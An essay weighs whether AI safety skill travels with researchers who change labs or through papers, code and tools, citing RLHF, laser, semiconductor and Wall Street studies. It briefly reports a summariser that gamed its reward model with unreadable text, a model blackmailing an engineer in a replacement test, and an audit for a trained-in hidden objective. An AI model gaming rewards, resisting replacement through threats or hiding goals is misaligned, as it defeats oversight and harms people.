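# Movement of researchers between AI labs as a channel for safety know-how

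## Safety know-how and the ways researchers move

Practical skill in AI safety spreads partly through researchers who move between AI labs. These researchers train and test AI models at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, at non-profit evaluators and in government institutes, and some have worked at two or three of these in turn. Skill also spreads through papers, released code and shared software. Which channel spreads the most skill matters to anyone staffing a new safety body, because if outsiders could learn the work by reading, it would have little reason to compete for people who have already done it.

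*Safety know-how* is the practical skill of making AI models behave as intended and testing whether they do.

### Teaching a model what people prefer

After its first round of training, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a model that was given the opening words of a sentence about the American president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then rambled through loosely related facts and scraps of web pages. A model with further training gave a two-sentence answer and stopped. Part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns from their choices.

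Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, set out to reproduce an RLHF project that OpenAI had published in 2020, on summarising posts from the forum Reddit. The recipe has three steps. Developers first train the model to imitate summaries that people wrote. They then train a second model, the reward model, to score summaries so that the ones people preferred come out higher. For a post $x$, a preferred summary $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, training minimises

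$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. In the last step the first model writes new summaries and adjusts itself to earn a high total reward,

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has drifted from its state after the first step, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift counts against it.

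All of this fits on a page, and a competent programmer could start from it. Huang and colleagues, who worked at the software company Hugging Face, the research institute Mila and elsewhere, listed more than 20 further details that affect whether it works. Some are ordinary habits that cause problems here. Programmers pad short training examples with a marker, and they commonly reuse the end-of-text marker. Training then ignores that marker, so the model often fails to learn when to stop writing. Dropout, a routine technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, makes the model's probabilities change from one pass to the next, which makes the drift penalty unreliable.

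OpenAI's paper left out other details or got them wrong. Its formula for the starting weights of the reward model's last layer differs from the one in OpenAI's code, and Huang and colleagues took the paper's version for a typo. OpenAI reported a million training episodes, but the data set held only 116,722 examples, so Huang's team made an "educated guess" that OpenAI had gone through the data repeatedly. Their smallest reward model picked the human-preferred summary 77% of the time in one batch of OpenAI's comparisons but only 51% of the time, about chance, in another. OpenAI had published little about how the batches differed, though somebody who had run the labelling might well have known.

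High scores can also be misleading. Two runs of the smallest model, with one billion parameters, earned higher total reward than the others of that size, which made them the best by the project's own objective. Yet a separate judge, GPT-3.5, rated their summaries above the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. That figure doesn't measure human opinion, but when Huang and colleagues read the output, they found sentences with the spaces removed. The model had learned to produce text that the reward model scored highly and no reader would want. Practitioners learn to read the samples and to be suspicious when the drift term climbs as it did in those two runs.

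A large part of a researcher's know-how is knowing which runs to distrust. Lambert reports that scores from repeated tests of the same models varied by about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and by about 0.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A one-point gain may therefore be luck on GPQA but probably is not on MMLU. If the MMLU score falls by 10 or 20 points in a training job, something in the set-up is broken, and better data will not fix it. Researchers also have reason to distrust published scores. Lambert recalls papers in which small models beat GPT-4 on automatic chat benchmarks but then did poorly in general use.

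Most of what finished papers leave out is the search for settings that work. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the team scanned a variety of settings and "ended up using" a set with a drift weight of 0.001. Huang and colleagues used 0.05. The two figures do not conflict, because the tasks and models differ, but a newcomer with both papers has two values fifty times apart and no record of the settings that failed. Lambert estimates that the search for a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the last few training runs. The team behind Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations before it had a final model.

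Geoffrey Irving, who has led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described two such episodes in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. In the summer of 2017, he said, two colleagues at OpenAI tried RLHF on language and it did not work. The method later made ChatGPT possible, so someone who was there would know not to read too much into one failure. The second episode involved Sparrow, a DeepMind model that had learned to answer factual questions without racist remarks. When the team then trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. Irving says experiences like that are part of why he does not trust good behaviour to carry over to new settings. Someone who only read the anecdote would not necessarily think to test the poems.

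### Written and unwritten knowledge

*Codified knowledge* is what someone has recorded in papers, code, data or manuals that others can use without meeting the author. *Tacit knowledge* is what a person can do but has not written down, or cannot fully write down. Often knowledge is tacit only because nobody has made the effort to record it yet. Huang and colleagues turned a good deal of unwritten practice into a public list, and their larger models outperformed the one OpenAI had released. Lambert's book is an attempt to do the same for a whole field.

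Some of this know-how may be hard to write down, though. Lambert advises people to develop an intuition for which benchmarks rarely move, but the intuition itself isn't written down, and people get it by evaluating many models.

Know-how can be secret even when it is written down, as in a lab's internal manual that outsiders cannot use. Such a manual may be a *trade secret*, meaning valuable information that a company keeps confidential and can sue to protect. Someone who leaves the lab takes both their knowledge of the manual and their practical skill with them. Some employers also try to delay the effect of a departure with a *non-compete clause*, a contract term that bars a former employee from joining a rival for a set time.

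Economists call it a *knowledge spillover* when one organisation benefits from another's research without paying its full cost. The reproduction of OpenAI's summariser was a spillover through a paper and code. A spillover would occur through people if a company recruited an engineer whose former employer had paid for thousands of failed experiments. Gaining outside knowledge through recruits is called *learning-by-hiring*. The *mover* leaves one organisation, the *source*, and joins another, the *host*. How much the host gains depends partly on its *absorptive capacity*, its ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. An organisation with no computing cluster and nobody who has ever run a training job might gain rather little from an expert in diagnosing broken training jobs.

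### Why safety and capability skill come in one person

*Capability know-how* is practical skill in making AI models more powerful, such as running large training jobs. At least among those who work on training, mostly the same people have both this and safety know-how, which complicates policy.

Many of the skills used in RLHF are useful for other kinds of training. Huang and colleagues note that an RLHF program typically has to hold three or four models in memory at once, which is the sort of engineering problem that any large training run poses. Choosing learning rates, repeating runs with different random seeds and spotting a broken job are useful whatever the training is for. Lambert describes a related method that applies reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers to improve performance on them, and someone who can debug RLHF has a head start on debugging this method.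 Lambert also says that preference training, which adjusts a model to what people like, brings a smaller improvement in capabilities.

Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that technical safety work in labs both improves safety and speeds up AI progress overall. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". His own work has contributed to both safety and AI progress. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* introduced him as a contributor to the original papers on TensorFlow, a general software library for machine learning, and as a co-author of the original RLHF paper.

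This argument rests on the content of the work and one senior researcher's testimony, and it has limits. A theorist who proves results about oversight schemes may never have run a large computing job, and a specialist in *pretraining*, the first and most general stage of training, may know little about testing for deception.

### Who the movers work for, and how they move

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The three that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, which makes Gemini. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that tests such models and assesses their risks. It takes no payment for risk assessments, though labs give it access to models. Apollo Research also evaluates models and focuses on *scheming*, a model's covert pursuit of goals its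 developers did not intend. A *safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the British science department. *Alignment* is the effort to make an AI system pursue what people intend. Irving co-founded Resolution, a non-profit, to work on aligning systems far beyond human ability.

Researchers move between these organisations in at least six ways, and each could carry different know-how. The claims below about what each carries are inferred from the nature of the move, not measured.

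- A single hire carries what one person can do without the old colleagues and tools. Jacob Coxon did pretraining research at OpenAI and joined Anthropic in 2026, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, so his was mainly capability know-how. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team that summer to join METR, as Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, reported.
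- A group hire could bring a working team's division of labour and shared habits along with its members' skills. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, mentions several former OpenAI staff who had gone to Anthropic, but a run of hires to one destination is a group hire only if the people arrive as a team.
- A spin-off company could carry a whole way of working, since the founders choose what to rebuild and what to drop. Anthropic, whose founders quit OpenAI, is the obvious case.
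- A move into government could carry the ability to judge a lab's claims about its own models. Irving went from DeepMind to AISI in April 2024. The lab's training systems do not come along.
- A move back to a lab, from an evaluator or a government post, could carry knowledge of how outsiders test models and what evidence satisfies them. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes a related inward move, from a grant-maker to a job helping to design Claude's character.
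- A temporary placement could carry knowledge both ways, because the visitor goes home. Its main form in AI is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's while employed elsewhere.

The embedded evaluator is the newest of these arrangements. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. It also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This encouragement may matter more than the laptops, since people usually pass on unwritten knowledge in conversation. The access given to embedded evaluators varies, however. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026)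 argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

### Where the views part

People who disagree about what these moves do for safety can usually agree on everything above. They part over four questions.

It is unclear how much safety know-how is tacit. If it is mostly unwritten tips, a few more lists like that of Huang and colleagues would make researchers who move between labs less important, but such lists would not have that effect if it is mostly judgement that comes from running hundreds of jobs.

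Researchers who change labs may not be able to use all their safety know-how at the new one. Their skills may depend on the old lab's computing power, internal tools and colleagues, and some of what they remember may belong to the old lab.

A recruit can do excellent safety work for years without anyone else at the host lab getting better at it, in which case the lab will lose the know-how when the recruit leaves.

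A researcher who helps a second lab find its broken training runs may also help it build a stronger model sooner. Whether the move improves safety depends on which lab the researcher joins, what the first lab loses, and how the added safety compares with the added speed.

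## The view that know-how travels in people

The argument that safety know-how travels mainly through researchers who change labs has three steps. Much research skill is unwritten. People learn unwritten skill by working beside someone who already has it. The skill therefore reaches a new organisation when such a person goes there. Decent evidence supports each step, though nearly all of it comes from lasers, computer chips and biotechnology rather than AI. The last step is the weakest, because someone can teach an organisation's staff a good deal during a week's visit without taking a job there.

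### Why an employer cannot fence knowledge in

The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that competitive markets pay for too little research. Much of his argument rests on information being an unusual good to sell. It costs very little to pass on, and any buyer can reproduce it, so the seller loses the monopoly with the first sale. Buyers also cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it without paying.

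Patents and similar rights help, but Arrow thought knowledge would always leak past them. A firm that puts information to productive use reveals some of it. It is also hard to define in law where one item of information stops and a similar one starts. Employees change firms and take what they know with them, so property rights are "only a partial barrier". For example, a researcher who has watched one lab give up on a dozen ways of training a reward model can skip all twelve at her next lab. She can do this without copying a file, and it would be hard to say exactly what she took.

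Arrow saw both a benefit and a drawback in the leak. Once information exists, society gains most if everyone can use it, but firms then have less reason to pay for producing it. A lab faces this problem if it funds thousands of failed alignment experiments and then loses the people who learned from them, although the public may not mind if a rival's models become safer as a result. Arrow also suspected that in research "individual talents count for a good deal more than the firm", and suggested that funders could contract with individuals directly if those individuals could rent the equipment. He had no data for this, and the rental condition is demanding when the equipment is a computing cluster.

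All of this concerns secrets, on the assumption that they are easy to pass on. If they were, a recruit could tell new colleagues everything useful in a few afternoons, and a lab could make the recruit unnecessary by publishing. The case that researchers' moves matter for spreading know-how therefore also depends on some skills being hard to pass on, even when the people who have them are fairly willing to share them.

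### The laboratories that could not copy a laser

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins found such a case among physicists. The TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser was a gas laser that ran at higher pressure than its predecessors to give more power. The hard part was keeping the electrical discharge through the gas even, because at those pressures it tends to break down into arcs. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one working in early 1968 and announced it in 1970, after two years of military secrecy. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

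In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his study because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had got one working.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. Apart from Origin, every laboratory that succeeded had been in touch with one that already had a laser running. Their staff visited it, telephoned it, or spent time there, and when the first attempt failed, as it often did, they visited and telephoned again.

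Some of the difficulty came from scientists withholding information. Physicists wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority, and a member of Origin told Collins that what you publish proves you have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". University laboratories that saw themselves as competitors let visitors look around and answered their questions but volunteered nothing, so a visitor who did not yet know what to ask was unlikely to learn what they were withholding.

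The larger difficulty was that the people with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One of them had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked. A physicist at Origin saw that another laboratory's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, a part that people then thought insignificant, and he said he could see this only because of previous experience. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not get it to work or find out why, and gave up.

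The electrodes are the clearest example. A source laboratory supplied equations for their curved shape and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found this impossible. Another British laboratory had roughed out the shape with templates and a file, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. The equations were correct as far as anyone knew, but a newcomer needed to hear from someone who had made electrodes that the shape didn't have to be so precise.

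Huang and colleagues had a similar experience when they reproduced OpenAI's summariser. The published recipe was mostly right, and much of their work was finding out which departures from it mattered.

Second-hand contact was not enough either. Two people told Collins about failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that taught another had a working laser of its own.

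His study is weaker support for *hiring*, though. Of the twelve transfers of technique he traced, only four involved a longer stay, through visiting fellowships, student placements and periods of work at the source laboratory. The others happened through visits and calls. Physicists needed access to someone who had used the technique, and they could often get that without anybody changing employer.

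Collins also acknowledged that he had picked his example to illustrate a thesis. He called the area "untypically suitable" for it because the field was new and the work was experimental, so much of the skill was still unfamiliar and was embodied in visible objects. The literature later improved, with an article that gave scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory was trying to build from it when Collins wrote. Its members began by telephoning the article's authors to check the tolerances, and after the call they changed the electrode material. Collins did not yet know whether they would succeed.

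Collins (2001) later included personal contact in his definition of tacit knowledge, so it is nearly true by definition that unwritten skill spreads that way. He also came to doubt that tacit knowledge belongs mainly to individuals. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, reports his view that an important part of it is collective, including the craft knowledge that laboratories pass on by exchanging staff. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compared science to learning a language or a culture. One native speaker can teach a language, but slowly. By analogy, a lab that recruits one member of a skilled team should probably expect to gain less than a proportional share of the team's abilities.

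### Engineers who change jobs, and scientists who stay put

If skill moves with people, companies should learn faster in places where people change jobs often. AnnaLee Saxenian (1996), in *Inside-Out*, argued that frequent job changes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the belt of technology companies around Boston. The two regions had roughly the same technology employment in 1975. Over the next fifteen years, firms in Silicon Valley created about 150,000 technology jobs, three times as many as firms along Route 128. Saxenian credits the Valley's open labour markets and dense social networks, through which companies learned from one another while competing hard. Around Boston, large self-sufficient corporations prized loyalty and secrecy, and information tended to stay inside them.

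*Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2010) quotes a passage from Saxenian's 1994 book reporting that average yearly turnover in the Valley's electronics firms exceeded 35% during the 1970s and reached 59% in small firms. At 35% a year, a company hires the equivalent of its whole staff again in about three years. Employers sued people who left, but the cases dragged on or resolved little, and most firms came to accept turnover as an unavoidable part of doing business there, much as one would expect from Arrow's reasoning.

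However, Saxenian's comparison of two regions cannot isolate the effect of job-hopping. She gives reasons to rule out property costs, wages, taxes and defence spending as the explanation. But northern California also received two or three times as much venture capital a year as Massachusetts in the 1980s, and its firms relied more on outside suppliers and open technical standards. She presents mobility as one part of a regional system.

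One of her cases also shows that people can carry the wrong know-how with them. William Poduska founded the computer maker Apollo on Route 128 in 1980, and its entire management team came with him from Prime Computer, an older company nearby. They ran Apollo much like the region's big minicomputer firms, with its own operating system and central processor. By most accounts Apollo had a better product than its Californian rival, Sun Microsystems, and a two-year head start. But Sun pulled ahead in 1987. Its young founders had adopted a common operating system, UNIX, and published their specifications. A safety team that left a frontier lab together might likewise bring the lab's blind spots along with its skills.

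In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) looked more directly for a link between job moves and the flow of knowledge, using patents for important semiconductor inventions. A patent lists its inventors and usually the company that owns it, so researchers can follow an engineer from firm to firm. Patents also cite earlier patents, which gives a rough record of whose ideas the inventors built on. In some regions, especially Silicon Valley, later patents disproportionately cited local ones, and this pattern was stronger where engineers moved more between local firms.

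The result fits the argument, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. First, Singh and Agrawal point out that such comparisons tend to overstate the effect of a move, because a firm may hire an engineer and cite her patents for the same reason, such as a plan to enter her field. Their before-and-after method still found that the hiring firm's use of a recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 202%. Second, a patent is codified knowledge. Citations are evidence that people help even published ideas to travel, but extending that to skills nobody wrote down requires a further inference.

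Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer studied the birth of American biotechnology firms between 1976 and 1989 in a 1998 paper. They identified "star" scientists, who had published unusually many discoveries of genetic sequences, and found that the number of active stars in an area was among the best predictors of where and when new firms appeared. They argued that the techniques were so new that few people could use them, which made these scientists valuable and tied the firms to the places where these scientists worked. This advantage would shrink as the techniques spread.

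Many of the star scientists kept their university posts and worked with a firm on the side. So the biotechnology evidence, like the laser evidence, most strongly supports the value of having an experienced person nearby. It gives less support to the idea that the person must change employers.

### The same argument about AI researchers

The most sought-after AI researchers bring more than the contents of papers and code, according to *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, a June 2026 Axios report on a run of departures that included two prominent Google DeepMind researchers. They have judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists whom every lab wants.

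Judgement about ideas is tacit knowledge, like that of Collins's physicists. Experience of enormous experiments is scarce partly because very few organisations can afford to run them. The ability to recruit may matter for the transfer of research know-how, though it isn't research know-how itself, because a recruit whose former colleagues follow could rebuild part of the old team's shared practice.

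Axios describes these qualities but doesn't measure how much each is worth, and the people it describes are known mainly for work on capabilities or science. The fierce bidding for them shows that labs believe their skill will move with them, but it doesn't prove that it will. Labs may also be paying for a famous name or for the other people who will follow.

For alignment work, the evidence is mostly researchers' accounts of their own careers. Irving's memories of RLHF's early failure and of Sparrow's poems, like Lambert's advice on benchmarks, support the claim that people learn this work by doing it. They do not show whether recruits teach it to a new employer's staff, and people tend to recall the episodes that taught them something.

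### What would follow for safety work

If the argument holds for AI safety, a new evaluation team with someone who has trained reward models should spot a broken one sooner than a team with the same papers, code and computing power but no such person. The experienced member could do this without remembering any secret, as long as they had seen unreadable text get high scores before and thought to read the samples.

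The failure of Collins's middlemen suggests that the kind of experience matters more than seniority. A former executive who supervised a lab's safety testing may know every procedure and still be unable to teach anyone to run the tests. A junior engineer who ran them every week might be the better hire for teaching, though perhaps not for negotiating with the lab.

If people do not know which parts of their practice make it work, as the laser builders often did not, then a departing researcher will leave things out of a handover document even with plenty of time and good intentions. This is also a reason not to rely on a questionnaire or an hour's interview with somebody who has left.

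Much of the benefit might not require a permanent move. Eight of Collins's twelve transfers needed only visits and calls. METR's researchers inside Anthropic could therefore in principle learn a great deal there and bring it back to METR, provided that Anthropic's staff volunteer information rather than just answer questions.

The analogy with lasers is weakest on copying, because software is easier to copy than equipment. A copied program is identical to the original, but the failed laser differed from the original in some way its builders couldn't find. Huang and colleagues got good results by working from OpenAI's paper, code and data, whereas no laser builder succeeded from written sources. This is a counterexample, at least for methods whose developers have released that much. It is weaker evidence about frontier training, where labs keep much of their code private.

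Equipment costs, however, make the TEA laser an imperfect guide to AI labs. An ordinary physics department could afford a TEA laser, so a laboratory that learned to build one could use that skill immediately. Skill at running huge training jobs is usable only with a large cluster, although an institute without one could still use skill in reading a model's outputs. The small electronics firms of the 1970s and the biotechnology start-ups are imperfect guides for the same reason.

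AI research may also come to depend less on people. Axios notes that companies are racing to automate more of it while bidding for the few people who can direct it. If AI systems take over running and checking experiments, some of the judgement that engineers now acquire through practice could end up in a company's models and tools, which departing engineers cannot take with them. A safety institute would then gain less from recruiting engineers and more from access to those systems.

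The most serious difference is that a laser builder knows at once whether the lesson has worked. In safety work, a model can pass every test its developers thought of and still behave badly in a setting they did not try, as Sparrow did with poetry. A host lab could therefore hire someone with excellent credentials, adopt all of that person's habits, and have no quick way to tell whether it had acquired the skill or only something that looked the same, as the group with the failed copy had.

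## The view that papers, tools and teams matter more than individual movers

Some people doubt that one recruit brings much know-how from one AI lab to another, for two reasons. The first is that most of what a safety researcher knows is already public, so other organisations can read it or download it. The second is that researchers do good work because of their colleagues, computing power and internal tools, which they can't take with them. These reasons lead to different advice for a new safety body. If the knowledge is public, the body can hire good readers and programmers without competing for veterans. If good work depends on the lab's resources, the body needs equipment and whole teams, and reading can't replace them.

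### What anyone can read or download

Labs publish much of their safety research in papers, and they usually release a major new model with a *system card*, which describes the tests they ran and the results. In May 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model read emails suggesting that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. A month later, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models from several other companies and released code for the test, so evaluators elsewhere could run it without recruiting anyone from Anthropic.

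Some publications record judgement as well as results. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have and explains why at length. People working on such questions elsewhere can now read reasoning they might otherwise have heard only from a former Anthropic employee.

Software can pass on more know-how than a paper because people can run it. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework for testing AI models. Inspect sends tasks to a model, lets it use tools inside a sealed-off computer environment, scores the answers and keeps a log. Each of these steps has pitfalls that an evaluator would otherwise learn about from mistakes or from a colleague. Anthropic used Inspect to build Petri, an open tool released in October 2025 that uses AI agents to probe a model for bad behaviour.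 This let a frontier lab benefit from a government institute's practical experience without anyone having to change jobs.

Labs can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's public models, with certain safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Each company learned how its models did on tests its own staff had not designed, which is part of what it might hope to gain by hiring a tester from the other.

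The best AI evidence for this view is still Huang and colleagues' success in reproducing OpenAI's summariser from public material. Another argument is scale, since a researcher can join only one lab at a time but everyone can read the same paper. If a hundred organisations each learn a tenth as much from a paper as they would from hiring its author, together they gain ten times as much as the one organisation that does hire the author.

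### What happens to a scientist's ideas after a move

If papers carry knowledge well on their own, where their authors work should matter little. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat (2012), in *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space*, tested this on 9,483 elite American life scientists, chosen for heavy funding, high citation counts, many patents or major honours. Between 1975 and 2004, 2,894 of them moved between academic institutions at least 50 miles apart, and the rest served as a comparison group.

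A new job can change the quality of a scientist's later work, so the study's main results concern only articles and patents that came out before the move. The researchers paired each one with a similar one by a scientist who did not move. Paired articles came from the same journal and year, and had similar numbers of authors and similar citation records before the move. One pair consists of two 1981 articles from *Cell*, which had 73 and 67 citations by 1985. Masayasu Nomura, who led the work on one of them, moved from the University of Wisconsin to the University of California, Irvine, in 1986.

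The researchers then asked whether the gap between the twins changed after the move:

$$E[\Delta C_t] = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{AFTER}_t + f(\text{AGE}_t) + \gamma$$

Here $\Delta C_t$ is the mover's citations in a given year minus the twin's, $\text{AFTER}_t$ switches from 0 to 1 when the scientist moves, $f(\text{AGE}_t)$ adjusts for the scientist's age, and $\gamma$ is a constant difference for each pair. The effect of the move is $\beta_1$. They estimated it separately for citations from within 25 miles of the old institution and within 25 miles of the new one. For scientists who stayed, they picked a "new" location at random from the movers' destinations.

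| Change in yearly citations after the move | Around the old institution | Around the new institution |
|---|---|---|
| Articles citing the scientist's articles | +0.026 (could be zero) | +0.069 |
| Patents citing the scientist's articles | −0.026 | +0.007 (could be zero) |
| Patents citing the scientist's patents | −0.121 | +0.041 |

These numbers are small because the starting points were small. The average mover's patent had collected only 0.37 citations around the old institution in the about four and a half years before the move, so a fall of 0.121 *a year* relative to its twin is large.

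People who think papers matter more than movers can point to the top row. After the move, scientists around the old institution cited the mover's articles about as much as before, so they apparently did not need the author nearby. Even before the move, only about 7% of the citations to these articles came from the author's own area. Most people who used the work were elsewhere and had presumably read it.

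People who think individual movers matter can point to the same row. Scientists around the new institution could have read those articles all along, but they cited them more once the author had arrived. The internet did not make the author's presence less useful. The gain at the new location was 0.164 citations a year for articles from 1995 to 2003 and 0.046 for earlier ones, although Azoulay and colleagues warn that other things changed over those years.

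Both readings have weaknesses. Citations at the new location began rising about two years before the move, which suggests that institutions recruited people whose work already interested them. Singh and Agrawal had a similar concern about firms. At the old location, steady citations could mean that the articles were enough, or that former colleagues had already learned what they needed or kept in touch. Azoulay and colleagues describe an earlier study by Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale, which found that after inventors moved, their new patents drew about 50% more citations from their former location than if they had never lived there. Scientists also cite some work out of courtesy or habit, and those citations would continue whether or not anyone was learning from the work.

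The patent results matter more for AI labs, because companies made over 80% of the patent citations and under 4% of the article citations. Companies seem to have kept up less with a scientist's inventions after the scientist left the area. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that many firms have limited ability to absorb outside research and need to talk to the scientist before they can turn the work into a product. However, citations from patents to other patents began to fall almost four years before the move, though the early decline was slight and uncertain. Some scientists may therefore have left because local companies were already losing interest.

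It isn't obvious which row of the table an AI lab belongs in. A frontier lab is a company, but its researchers read and write papers much as academics do, so it may be able to use a paper well without talking to the author. A new government office with few technical staff looks more like the firms that needed that conversation. If so, publication helps least when someone is starting a safety team from nothing.

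The study also left out scientists who moved into industry and, like the semiconductor patent studies, tracked only knowledge that had been written down. These limits affect both sides of the argument.

### What the publications leave out

The usual reply to the argument that publication spreads know-how is that papers mostly report what worked. Lambert's estimate of the computing power used to search for a training recipe gives some idea of how much experience goes unpublished. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also leaves out failures. It explains what character the company wants the model to have, but not which attempts to train that character failed, which a former employee might remember.

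Labs may also be publishing less of what rivals could use. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to wait six months before publishing generative AI papers that it considered strategic. Security is another reason to withhold details. A full account of how a lab tests whether its model can help with a biological weapon might help someone build one, so the most dangerous areas of testing are probably among the worst documented.

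This reply is stronger for training than for testing. A lab has a commercial reason to keep its method for training a model to follow instructions secret, because competitors could use it. A test of whether a model will resort to blackmail has less commercial value, and publishing it makes the lab look responsible. An institute that only evaluates finished models could therefore learn more from public material than one that wants to train safer models itself. This is an inference from the labs' incentives, and nobody seems to have measured it.

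### Star analysts who changed banks

The argument from teams and tools would hold even if labs published nothing. On this view, employers overestimate how much of a researcher's performance is their own, because they only see the researcher working with the organisation's help.

Most of the evidence comes from Wall Street. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004), in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stock analysts research the companies in an industry and advise investors on their shares. An analyst counted as a star if *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll of professional money managers ranked them among the best covering an industry. In 1996 fewer than 5% of American analysts qualified.

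Analysts are a good test because little besides their employer changes when they move. Most lived around New York and did not have to relocate, and they kept covering the same industry for much the same clients. If their performance changed, the most likely cause was the new bank. Of the people the researchers interviewed on Wall Street, 85% believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the employer.

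46% of the star analysts did poorly in the year after they changed banks. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. A former Merrill Lynch analyst told Groysberg and colleagues about spending three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour. Some industry data that had been readily available at Merrill did not exist at the new bank.

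How far the analysts' performance fell depended on where they went and whether they went alone. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found the steepest declines among stars who moved to weaker firms or moved without colleagues. Stars who moved between firms of similar strength did worse for two years and then recovered. Those who joined stronger firms or brought members of their team showed no significant decline.

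The strongest part of the case is that the analysts' decline after moving depended so much on where they went. If banks poach analysts at their peak, some decline would follow anyway, but that doesn't explain the difference between destinations. The comparison is still not an experiment, since the analysts who could get an offer from a stronger bank, or persuade colleagues to come along, may have been better or more adaptable than the rest.

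The size of the decline also depended on the old employer. Anand (2012), in *Chasing Stars*, a review of Groysberg's later book on these analysts, reports that performance fell most among those who left Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs, which trained analysts thoroughly in the firm's own way of working. It fell least among those who left Salomon Brothers and Credit Suisse First Boston, which did less to tie skills to the firm. Researchers who do very good work at a lab with excellent internal tools and training may likewise do less well elsewhere.

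Surgery provides a cleaner comparison, because many heart surgeons operate at more than one hospital in the same year. In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano used patient deaths to measure these surgeons' performance at each hospital. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations performed there, but not with the number performed elsewhere. The surgeon's training and manual skill were the same at each hospital, so some of the benefit of practice must have come from familiarity with a particular team or building.

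### What a safety researcher leaves behind

For a researcher who trains models, the closest equivalent to Merrill's assistants and data is training infrastructure, meaning the computing cluster and the software that divides a job among thousands of chips, restarts it when a machine fails and records what happened. At an organisation without these systems, a researcher who knows exactly which experiment would show whether a reward model is broken may still need months to run it.

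Evaluators depend heavily on access to models. Lab staff can examine models before release, with safeguards off, along with the training data and the internal numbers, or *weights*, that determine a model's behaviour. In March 2025 Anthropic described an exercise in which four teams looked for a hidden objective that its researchers had trained into a model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. One failure doesn't prove much, but it suggests that even an excellent evaluator could lose much of their usefulness as soon as they leave a lab.

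Researchers also rely on colleagues to review their work, which is easier to overlook. At a large lab, a researcher can show a surprising result to somebody who has seen the same bug before and can explain it. The analyst research supports the idea that such colleagues matter. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Takes to Make ‘Star’ Hires Pay Off* reports that analysts did better the more high-quality colleagues they had, and that good salespeople and portfolio strategists also helped. The only veteran at a new institute may have no colleagues who can spot their mistakes.

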